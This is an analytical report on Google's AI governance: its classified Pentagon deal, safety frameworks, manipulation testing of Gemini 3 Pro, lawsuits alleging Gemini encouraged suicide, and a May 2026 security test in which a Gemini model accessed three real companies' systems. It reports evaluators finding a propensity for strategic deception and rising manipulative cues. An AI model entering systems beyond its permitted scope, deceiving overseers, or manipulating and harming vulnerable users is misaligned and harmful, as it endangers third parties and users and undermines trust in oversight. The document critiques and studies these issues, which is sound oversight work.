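Most of what is known about the classified agreement's terms comes from one report by The Information, a technology news outlet, which cited an unnamed source. Other outlets repeated that report, so their coverage adds little evidence. However, Axios separately confirmed the broad permission with a source.

The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that the two sides had agreed the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". IBTimes UK reported that the limit on autonomous weapons includes target selection. But the contract, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon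 AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, so critics considered the limits largely symbolic.

Both limits are narrower than the exclusions Google dropped in 2025. The 2018 surveillance clause protected people in every country, but the new limit covers only domestic surveillance. The 2018 weapons clause ruled out a kind of technology, while the new limit permits autonomous weapons if people supervise them "appropriately". Google would presumably have to accept the Pentagon's view of what is appropriate, because it cannot veto the decision.

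The Pentagon already has a similar rule, which requires weapon systems to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited the rule in a July letter to the defense secretary and asked how the department decides what level is appropriate. She also wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and warned that a standard permitting all lawful use could lead to civilian deaths and violations of civil liberties.

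Her objection also applies to Google's reviews. A company adopts principles partly to refuse some things that are legal. If a customer may do anything lawful, the law is the main limit on the contract, and the Principles can have an effect only before Google signs or through the limits it wrote into the agreement.

Such a contract might even permit a use that reviewers had rejected when they considered it separately. Suppose another supplier built voice-controlled drones for the Pentagon and used Gemini to interpret the commands. Google had dropped out of a contest for similar technology, but the reported terms might still allow this use because the soldier giving orders could count as human oversight. There is no evidence that this has happened. Google's reviewers could have prevented it by requiring the Pentagon to ask permission for each new use, but that would have given Google a veto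 over how the Pentagon used Gemini.

#### Could Google have held out for more?

Anthropic's experience suggests that insisting on limits is a serious risk for a company. Its contract had barred mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and Warren wrote that the Pentagon was in litigation to remove those terms. The government blacklisted Anthropic in February, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google could also reason that refusing would change little, since the Pentagon had seven other suppliers by May.

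Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms under its Pentagon contract, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If both accounts are right, the Pentagon was willing to let a supplier keep more control than Google did.

The value of OpenAI's discretion depends on how the company responds to requests. The Intercept (2026) found in the released documents that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would refuse military requests as rarely as possible. A company with full discretion can agree to such a request.

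Neither Congress nor the public could check these comparisons. In July, Warren complained that the department had given no details beyond the general permission and asked for the full terms of all eight agreements, including any differences between them. By September, Biddle had obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks but was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

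### Protests and resignations

Hours before the deal became public, more than 560 Google employees published a letter opposing classified military work. eWeek reported more than 600 signatories, many of them at Google DeepMind. Fewer employees signed than in 2018, when thousands petitioned against Project Maven, and this time Google did not withdraw.

Some employees then left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had quit over the contracts in June. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for over two years, resigned the same month. He later wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. If that is accurate, either management changed its mind or the people reassuring staff did not control the decision.

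Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She objected to the purpose of the work, which she thought would make it easier "to escalate the brutality of war", and better filters or monitoring would not address that objection.

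Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon was using its AI and only limited visibility into that use. He also considered current models "not robust enough" for military use. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, it is almost impossible for a person to check them all properly. Her warning is an argument against relying on the phrase "human oversight" in either the Principles or the contract, because a person can formally approve a decision without having had time to examine it.

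The published reports do not establish that Google's models select targets, but the concern is that Google might not find out if they did. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that former employees feared safeguards and human supervision would not be enough once the models were on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet.

Google answers that its agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, that it reviews contracts, and that employees can raise concerns safely. None of this addresses Kirsch's point about visibility. A review before signing can establish what the customer plans to do, but Google needs a way to see what the customer does afterwards.

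### When a contract changes the safeguards

The reported duty to adjust safety filters also affects the frontier evaluations. In a safety case for a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL), analysts might cite its high refusal rate on cyberattack requests and argue that Google would notice an account making many of them. If Google loosens the filters for one customer, the refusal rate no longer applies to that customer. If the model runs on a network Google can't monitor, the claim that Google would notice such an account may fail too.

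There are good reasons to adjust filters for an army. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents could hinder a military doctor planning treatment for exposed soldiers. But a change that helps the doctor can also weaken the evidence Google relied on when it approved the model.

Version 3.1 of the framework, which Google published ten days before the classified agreement, has several rules that could lead to a new assessment. The table shows whether a contract that only loosens safeguards would trigger each one.

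| Event | What Google must or may do | Does loosening safeguards trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| First external release of a new frontier model | Test it against the capability levels | No, if the model is already in use outside Google |
| A later version has materially greater abilities, which could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Test it again | No, because the abilities stay the same |
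| An external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse level | Find the remaining risk acceptable first | Yes, if the contract counts as a new deployment |
| Monitoring after release turns up new information | Google may update its assessment | Only if Google learns of a problem and chooses to act |
| Good reason to doubt the framework or Google's compliance with it | Review the framework early | Only if Google sees the change as that serious |

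Under the rule in the second row, Google might not have to do another full assessment if it trained a version of Gemini that rarely refused military requests, like the model the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. Google would check whether the extra training had given the model meaningful new abilities. It might find none, because the model could already do everything it was now willing to do, but this version might be much more dangerous if misused.

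Much therefore depends on the third row, which Google DeepMind has left open to interpretation. The glossary defines external deployments as releases "to entities outside of Google". On a strict reading, giving the Pentagon a version with different safeguards is a new release, and the governance function must judge its risk before it goes ahead. Other passages in the framework support this reading, since they describe tailoring safeguards "to each risk and use case" and judging the harm from "the proposed external deployment". On a looser reading, Google has already released the model, and the contract only changes its settings. The framework does not mention safeguards changed by contract, so Google could defend either reading.

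A risk assessment may include the chance that someone will turn off a safeguard, so a thorough safety case could have allowed for a customer with looser filters from the start. But including that chance is optional, and allowing for an unspecified change is less reliable than testing the actual one.

When a model falls below all the framework's levels, Google accepts it without relying on safeguards, so removing them does not change the conclusion. This reasoning is consistent as long as the tests placed the model correctly.

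#### How much the gap matters

The Pentagon's version would probably pass a new assessment for some dangers. The CCL for CBRN weapons concerns people with low to medium resources, which doesn't describe the US military. The military also vets the people who work with classified systems. The framework allows Google to treat a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one, which makes sense when the main worry is that a stranger will ask how to make a weapon.

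The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors". Google is unlikely to put its own government in that category, so a military strike on the wrong building or government surveillance of a foreign city would probably not count as misuse, however many people it harmed. Those risks fall under the deal review instead.

The model's own behaviour is a stronger reason for reassessment. A model at the tracked level for misalignment might undermine human control, and Google's suggested safeguards include monitoring the model and limiting what it can do. A trustworthy customer doesn't remove this risk, because it doesn't depend on users having bad intentions. If Google couldn't monitor the model on an air-gapped network, the Pentagon would have to, and Google would need evidence that the Pentagon did it well. Warren asked what testing the department does to compare models for particular tasks,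 which suggests that Congress didn't have that evidence either.

In the July 2025 contracts, Google and the other companies agreed to provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", including exercises to imagine future threats, according to a passage of Biddle's article republished by the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, called it dubious and dangerous to think that AI companies can usefully forecast these risks. If the forecasts are useful, Google's deal reviewers would benefit from them as much as the Pentagon would.

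Google could close the gap by adding a rule to the framework. If a contract removes or weakens a safeguard that a risk assessment relied on, the governance function would have to approve the changed version before the customer gets it. The rule would not give Google a veto over military operations or require it to see classified work. It would be practical because, under the reported terms, the Pentagon asks Google to help adjust the filters, so Google should know about each change before making it.

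## Gemini 3 and psychological harm: one risk under two sets of rules

A chatbot can harm its own user by changing what that person believes, feels or does, whereas the military contracts raised the risk that a customer would harm other people. Google deals with the risk to users under two sets of rules. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, testers measure whether a model could manipulate people well enough to contribute to severe harm. Under the product rules, they look for specific kinds of harmful answer, such as encouraging suicide or giving false medical advice. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, went through both sets of checks.

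Suppose a chatbot persuades a lonely man to stop taking his medication, and he becomes ill. The same harm would fall under the framework if an extremist group had set up the chatbot to do this to thousands of people, but under the product rules if the chatbot had persuaded him by agreeing with everything he wrote.

### What the manipulation level requires

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it could manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as they interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". In version 3.1, Google DeepMind explains that "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI.

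These conditions exclude a model that badly misleads a few people by chance, because it does not change beliefs systematically. They also exclude harm in any setting that Google has not identified as high-stakes. Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, which requires an attacker, and there is no attacker when somebody becomes dependent on a chatbot at home.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. A process harm occurs when a manipulative technique bypasses a person's reasoning, whatever they then decide. An outcome harm is the economic, physical, psychological or social damage that follows. The framework focuses on outcome harms, so it covers psychological damage if there is enough of it.

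Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent", and it may change the level substantially. It argues against protecting the model's weights more strongly than level 2+ because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning fits a propaganda campaign, which journalists and opponents can expose, but it doesn't fit a private conversation well because nobody else sees it.

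### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

The main test was an experiment on 610 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 421 had a conversation of several turns with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same kind of position. Google DeepMind's internal ethics committee, made up of academics from outside the company, approved the study.

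Participants rated the direction and strength of their opinion before and after using the chatbot or reading flashcards. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. They calculated an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a change among the chatbot's users by the odds among the flashcard readers. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot was no more effective than the flashcards.

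On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had more effect than the cards. The two models did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and neither came near the alert thresholds, so Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. It did not give a figure for the thresholds alongside these results, so outsiders cannot tell how much more persuasive than the cards the model would have to be to reach them.

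A second, automated test counted how often the model tried to manipulate. A chatbot played a user facing a decision, and Gemini advised it under instructions either to persuade or simply to help. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions. Google saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring them. This result may matter more to ordinary users, because they use chatbots that nobody has instructed to manipulate them. But the CCL concerns misuse, so Google relied mainly on the experiment with people.

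The method comes from a larger research programme. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Chatbots tried to influence participants' simulated investments in some studies and their preferences among dietary supplements in others. The chatbots were least effective on health topics, and success in one field did not predict success in another. The second finding is a good reason for Google to test each setting separately, since a model that scores low on tests about petitions might not score low on tests about despair.

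King warned that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Her colleagues were still working out how to ethically test deeply held personal beliefs, on which people may be easier to influence. This limit is not Google's fault. Experiments can't reproduce the most dangerous conversations because no ethics committee should let researchers try to push vulnerable people into a crisis.

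Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers, according to Google DeepMind. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), however, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to persuade somebody on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, without any trick to get round its safeguards. The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never complied. The two groups probably used different prompts and scored the answers differently. A classifier may not flag a politely worded argument for an extreme view as "overtly" harmful. Both groups measured what the model would write, which is a matter for the content rules as much as for the CCL.

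### What the product rules cover

In the frontier tests, outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts decided that this might affect "user experience" in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at evading oversight. That is a reasonable answer under a framework for severe harm. But it leaves the deception to the people who review products, who work under the other set of rules, and Google did not explain what those reviewers did about it.

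Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six kinds of content that Gemini should not produce, including content that promotes suicide, encouragement of violence against people, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The list does not include sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear) or emotional reliance. The main public information on those two is a few sentences that Google published in February 2026.

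| Concern | What Google has published about its rules | What it has published about Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Content policy against promoting suicide | Included in a combined safety score |
| Medical advice | Content policy against advice that contradicts consensus | Included in a combined safety score |
| Users under 18 | "Heightened protocols and mitigations", and launch thresholds for child safety | Gemini 3 Pro met the child safety thresholds; no scores |
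| Sycophancy | No separate content policy in the model card | A claim of "specific gains", with no figure beside it |
| Emotional reliance | Research on relationships and users' mental wellbeing | No result in the model card |

Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro's combined score changed by −10.4% for text, +0.2% for several languages, and +3.1% for answers about images. Lower scores appear to be better, since Google DeepMind concluded that the new model was safer overall and described the small increases as "non-egregious". The tone of refusals improved by 7.9%. The score on a test of unjustified refusals, which uses borderline requests that the model could answer safely, changed by +3.7%.

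These figures are differences in percentage points, so they do not show how often the model fails. A fall from 12% to 1.6% would appear as −10.4%, and so would a fall from 40% to 29.6%. Google warns that readers cannot compare the figures with scores in earlier Gemini model cards, because it has since changed the tests. Readers also cannot use them to compare Gemini with another company's chatbot, because Google chose the questions and measured only against its own older model. Because one score covers hate speech, sexual content and suicide together, an improvement in one could hide a decline in another.

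The scores also come from automated tests. Google staff checked the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Specialist red teams looked for problems outside the strict policies and reported no egregious concerns.

Google names "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of the model's two main risks. This weakness matters a great deal for psychological harm because people usually come to rely on a chatbot over weeks. *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, a summary posted on Google's developer forum, covers eight models from three companies, including two later Gemini models, in fourteen short scenarios. Under strict scoring, seven of the eight accepted the role of a person's only support in a crisis. The study is small and self-published, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem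 is, but it tests something that Google's published scores leave out.

### One user in a million

Imagine a chatbot with 500 million users that seriously harms one user in a million over a year. The expected number of victims is the number of users multiplied by the chance of harm to each:

500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 500 people.

If this chatbot were tested in an experiment like Google's, and each of the 421 participants faced the same risk as a user does over a whole year, the chance that even one would come to serious harm would be about 1 in 2,400. Researchers would need about three million participants for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. If all 421 came through unharmed, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1 in 140, which is about 7,000 times the rate in the example. The experiment is also designed to detect a shift across a group,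 and a chatbot that seriously harms one person in a million and leaves the rest unaffected would hardly change the average.

The content test does better, but it is still unreliable. Suppose each user has 100 conversations a year and an affected user is harmed in only one of them, so that one conversation in 100 million is dangerous. Good testers write difficult prompts, so each of theirs might be a thousand times more likely than an ordinary conversation to trigger the fault, a chance of 1 in 100,000. With 75,000 prompts, they would expect 0.75 dangerous answers and have a 47% chance of finding none. A single dangerous answer would be about 0.001% of the total, too little to show in a score rounded to a tenth of a percentage point.

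A person who read that one answer might still see how serious it was, which is the best argument for checking flagged answers by hand. But if the chatbot harms someone by mildly agreeing with them for weeks, every reply could comply with the content policy, so there may be no such answer to flag.

So the chatbot passes both tests and 500 people suffer serious harm. An attack that injured as many people would be a disaster. The comparison is incomplete because a chatbot also does good. If it talked two users in a million out of suicide, more people would die if it were withdrawn. The 500 would also be hard to identify, since many of the 500 million users would go through a mental health crisis in any year even without a chatbot.

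#### Whether any rule adds up the harm

The AI Principles reviews come closest, because reviewers already consider how large and how frequent a harm is. A reviewer who knew the number of users and the rate of harm could calculate the figure of 500 and weigh it against the benefits. But Google has not published a requirement that reviewers calculate such a total, or a total at which they must refuse or change a product.

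The words "expected harm" in the manipulation CCL suggest the same calculation, since expected harm is probability multiplied by size. A generous reader could argue that 500 serious injuries are harm "at severe scale", but the model in the example would still fall short of the CCL because it doesn't change people's beliefs systematically and no attacker is using it. Under Google DeepMind's rules, analysts consider how widely the company will deploy a model only after the model has reached a CCL, so they don't consider this for a model that has reached none, however many people use it.

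### What families allege

Two families have sued Google over Gemini. Their claims are allegations, and most of the public detail comes from the families' lawyers.

Joel Gavalas sued in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that this was the first such case against Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas first used Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). According to the lawsuit, he later talked to a voice version of the chatbot as if it were his wife and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September 2025 he went there, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. He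 killed himself a few days later. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reported that the family's lawyers blame the chatbot's design, which they say lets it keep up immersive stories for weeks and seem sentient.

Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It said the chatbot had made clear to Gavalas that it was AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The company added that its models generally do well in such conversations, but "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told O'Brien it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers.

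If both sides are right about the facts, the chatbot followed a safety rule many times and the man still died. A tester who looked for a referral to a crisis line would have passed those answers.

The complaint concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Gavalas upgraded to in August 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). Google released that model before the framework had a manipulation level. It was later the comparison model in the tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The two models were about equally good at changing people's minds, and both stayed well below the alert thresholds. So if the allegations are true, a model can do what the family describes and still get an unremarkable score. The experiment can still be a valid test of large-scale manipulation, but a good result wouldn't show that a model is safe for somebody in Gavalas's position.

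Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argued in July 2026 that nobody can base a liability claim on a supposed "hazard" in the words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, or on "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse. It also relied on the First Amendment. In its model card, Google presents refusals as a safety measure. Refusals can be both editorial and protective, but if the court accepts Google's argument, families will find it harder to challenge the company's choices about refusals with this kind of claim.

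The second case concerns a 13-year-old called Emma in the lawsuit. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, gives 4 November 2026 as the filing date. Her lawyers say she began heavily using AI Mode, a Gemini-based part of Google Search, on a school laptop in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They allege that the chatbot diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that neither her parents nor her school received an alert. She did not attempt suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

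Her parents, a North Carolina couple, sued in a California state court, and the case moved to federal court, as Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported. They are suing for negligence and defective design, and under California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026. They also allege that executives knew the Gemini model released in December 2025 was the most dangerous yet and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. Google's spokesperson told reporters that the company had shown crisis hotlines in search for years and had built "those same protections" into its AI search features. In the statement Common Dreams printed, he did not respond to the claim about the executives.

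Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the December model may be a different one. The allegations still involve nearly every product rule in the table: self-harm, medical advice, protection of minors and emotional reliance. They also concern the product as much as the model. A launch reviewer would need to know that children could open AI Mode on a school computer, and whether anyone would receive a warning if a child talked about suicide.

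Google was also involved in cases about another company's chatbot. In January 2026, Google and a firm that Fortune (2026) calls Companion.AI settled several lawsuits brought by families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. The filings contained no admission of liability.

### Whether a tracked level would close the gap

Version 3.1 has no Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for manipulation, even though TCLs cover "significant but not severe" harm, which seems to fit these cases. Google DeepMind says only that it may add TCLs for other risks as its analysis develops.

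Google has no capability level for significant manipulation risk, so its reason for accepting a model is weaker for manipulation than for biological and chemical weapons. It accepts a model that has reached no level because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to "significant or severe" risks. Testers can check this claim in full for weapons, which have a level for each kind of risk, but they can check only the severe part for manipulation. A model could fall well short of the manipulation CCL and still pose a significant risk that Google has never defined.

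A manipulation TCL modelled on the one for weapons would help somewhat. Google would have to assess the remaining risk of any model that reached it, and could then consider how many people would use the model and what had gone wrong before. However, the chatbot in the example would probably not reach this level either, because testers would still measure how well a model can sway people on purpose, and the harm in the example is rare and accidental.

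Google could instead base the level on what happens to users. The CCL for speeding up AI research already works this way. A similar TCL might apply once credible reports of serious psychological harm passed a set number across all products that use the model. A popular chatbot would reach that number sooner than an obscure one with the same fault, which is right if the aim is to limit total harm.

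Such a rule could reasonably go among the product rules. Much of the framework is about preventing the theft of a model's weights, which wouldn't help a lonely user, while product teams can add a parental alert or end a conversation. Google already studies logs and user feedback after a launch. To count these harms, it would have to examine whole conversations over weeks, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat, and compare the number of crises with the number expected among similar people who don't use the chatbot.

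## The May 2026 security test: harm before any launch

The families suing Google blame products it had already launched. In May 2026, however, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, the kind of work meant to make later launches safer. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several leading AI laboratories, was running the test. Most of what is known comes from statements by Google and Irregular and from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets relayed.

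### Who knew, and when

The model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player tries to retrieve information from a simulated target. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the target was a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but Irregular admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it was "unintentionally made available" in some of its test environments. In three runs the model gained access to a real company's systems. Google maintains that the model stopped each time it recognised its mistake.

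Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, about two months after the test, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). By then OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Google said nothing publicly until the Journal asked, and confirmed the intrusions on 18 September.

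Google says the three companies and federal authorities have been told, but the published statements don't include a date. It has not named the companies or the version of Gemini. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds only that the model wasn't Google's latest.

The two months before Google found out are more worrying than the seven weeks of silence that followed. Google would not have needed Irregular to tell it if it had watched the test or read the records soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found three intrusions by its own models when it reviewed its test transcripts. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

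It is also unclear when Irregular discovered the fault. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. If that day was in May, Irregular fixed the connection long before it told its clients what had happened, but if it was in July, the fault may have gone unnoticed for two months.

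### Google's reasons for not disclosing it

Google said it did not announce the intrusions because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered its mistake. The company compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a business pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately".

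The comparison is weak because a business that offers a bounty has invited people to look for flaws and told them what they may touch, while these three companies had invited nobody. A bounty hunter is also supposed to report a flaw promptly so that the owner can fix it. If the companies heard nothing before late July, their systems may have stayed open to real attackers for two months.

Google has a stronger case that this was not misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues similarly about the wider group of incidents that a model behaving aggressively in what it takes for an exercise is doing what the exercise called for, and that containment was missing. However, the shared name fully explains only one of the three intrusions. In the other two runs, according to Hindustan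 Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model entered systems belonging to other companies.

Adkins said the model had thought all three targets were within the scope of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The transcripts might show why it thought so and how much it did before it stopped. Without them, outsiders can't check the most reassuring part of Google's account.

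### Which review should have covered the test

A launch review would not have covered the test, because these reviews start when a team wants to release something. Google Cloud's deal reviews would not have covered it either, because they assess customers who want to buy AI from Google, and here Google was working with a company that tested Google's AI.

Any Google employee could have requested an AI Principles review of the work with Irregular, but Google did not mention one in the statements that reporters printed. A review on paper might not have helped much. Reviewers who asked what would happen if the model got online would probably have been told that the environment was isolated, and someone would still have had to check the connection.

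The Frontier Safety Framework treats testing as a way to measure risk. Version 3.1 has no rules on who must approve a hazardous test or how Google should supervise an outside evaluator. Google may have such rules in its contracts or internal security policies.

Version 3.1's exception for small releases to trusted testers might still have applied. Google DeepMind lets such a release skip the full capability assessment only if the governance function would accept the remaining risk "even if the model has reached" a tracked or critical level. This is a sensible rule for outside testers, because Google can't have a test's results before letting someone run it. The rule makes Google consider in advance what could go wrong if the model turned out to be dangerous.

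Google has not disclosed the facts that would show whether it had to follow that rule in May. If the model was already public, its first external release had already happened. If Google ran the model itself and only connected it to Irregular's environment, it could argue that it had released nothing.

Even if the rule did apply, it might not have led anyone to consider this kind of accident. The framework covers misuse by "threat actors" and risks from models that are misaligned or speed up AI research. Irregular was not a threat actor, and Google denies that the model was misaligned. A contractor's honest mistake combined with a model that followed instructions fits neither category. The framework does suggest sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, but as a way to protect Google's model weights, while in May other companies needed protection.

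The framework's disclosure rules would not have applied either. They cover a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) that endangers public safety, and three intrusions without reported damage fall well short of that. Google notified the authorities anyway, which is more than the framework calls for.

### Supervising the contractor

The faulty test environment also affected other companies. Meta reported a similar incident with Irregular in August, and Irregular has confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all came from the same issue.

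Constantin therefore sees the episode largely as a matter of managing a supplier. That usefully corrects the idea that four models escaped independently, but it doesn't clear the laboratories of responsibility. A company that hires someone to run a dangerous test can still insist on checking the isolation, watching the test and being told of any accident within days.

The parties don't seem to have agreed on what Irregular was supposed to do. OpenAI described the exercises that went wrong with its own models as "intended to be isolated from the internet". But an unnamed source told Sabin that such evaluations are typically connected to the internet, and that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, the accident began with an ambiguous agreement as well as a wrong setting. Google could have found that ambiguity before May by asking Irregular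 to write down what the model was allowed to reach.

A good reason to let models online during these tests is that attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Irregular made this argument in its post-mortem, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that by late August, AI laboratories and security firms were reconsidering how to test advanced models. A contractor is badly placed to decide alone how much realism is worth the risk to strangers, since it is paid to produce informative results.

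The British government's AI Security Institute had a comparable accident and has been more open about the remedy. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had given agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and that in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It also worked on how staff make decisions about risk during evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its work.

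Of these changes, live monitoring would have helped most in the Gemini case. It might not have prevented the first intrusion, but someone could have cut the connection before the next run and notified the companies the same day.

Google has published much less about what it changed. Adkins said Google had worked with its partner, Irregular, on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes", so the changes she described were Irregular's. She did not mention any change to how Google approves or monitors such tests. Google had also not replaced version 3.1 of the framework by then.

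Irregular's account is also incomplete. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that the company had not said how many incidents occurred in total. Outsiders therefore can't rule out further cases involving laboratories that have not come forward.

### Use inside the company

The May test is one example of how a model can do harm before any launch. Google's own employees use a model before its release, perhaps for months, to write code, run experiments or look for security flaws. The framework has covered some of this use since September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large-scale internal deployments can also pose a risk once a model is very good at AI research. Staff may build such a model into their development of other models, and it might then act in ways nobody directed.

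Google changed the rules again in version 3.1. The table shows when the governance function must approve internal use.

| Kind of capability level | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | No approval required | No approval required |
| Speeding up or automating AI research (CCLs) | Before "large scale" internal deployment, on the basis of a safety case | Before "high-risk" internal deployment, on the basis of a residual risk assessment with a safety case |
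| Misalignment | No approval required; the levels were "illustrative only" | Before "high-risk" internal deployment, on the basis of a residual risk assessment; no safety case at this tracked level |

Version 3.0 did not define "large scale". In version 3.1, "high-risk" refers to uses, such as automating AI research or building Google's internal security infrastructure, that could enable severe threats. The new test is better suited to the danger, because ten researchers who let a model run their experiments could create more risk than ten thousand employees who use it to summarise meetings. But Google decides which uses count as high-risk, and neither version requires approval for further development of a model.

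The safety case required at the acceleration level may come too late, because a model reaches that level only through actual use. Automating AI research is one of the uses that should wait for a safety case, but a model may not reach the level that triggers one until staff have already used it for this purpose. Alert thresholds could give some warning, and a model at the tracked misalignment level would need a risk assessment first.

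There is no internal check of this kind for cyberattacks. If a Google team runs an exercise like Irregular's on its own computers with a model that has reached the cyber CCL, Google must still protect the model's weights, but the framework doesn't require anyone to accept the remaining risk before the exercise starts. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions deal well enough with insider misuse. Those measures don't stop an honest employee from leaving a connection open by mistake, even if they work against dishonest ones.

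Google's view of the May intrusions could also affect later decisions about internal use. When assessing misalignment risk, its analysts may consider how often related events have happened and how likely a model is to misbehave. The intrusions would be mild evidence that Gemini is safe to use if the analysts treat them as a misconfigured test in which the model behaved well, but evidence against its safety if they treat them as a model entering systems without permission. Both readings have some merit, so the assessment should record which one the analysts chose and why.

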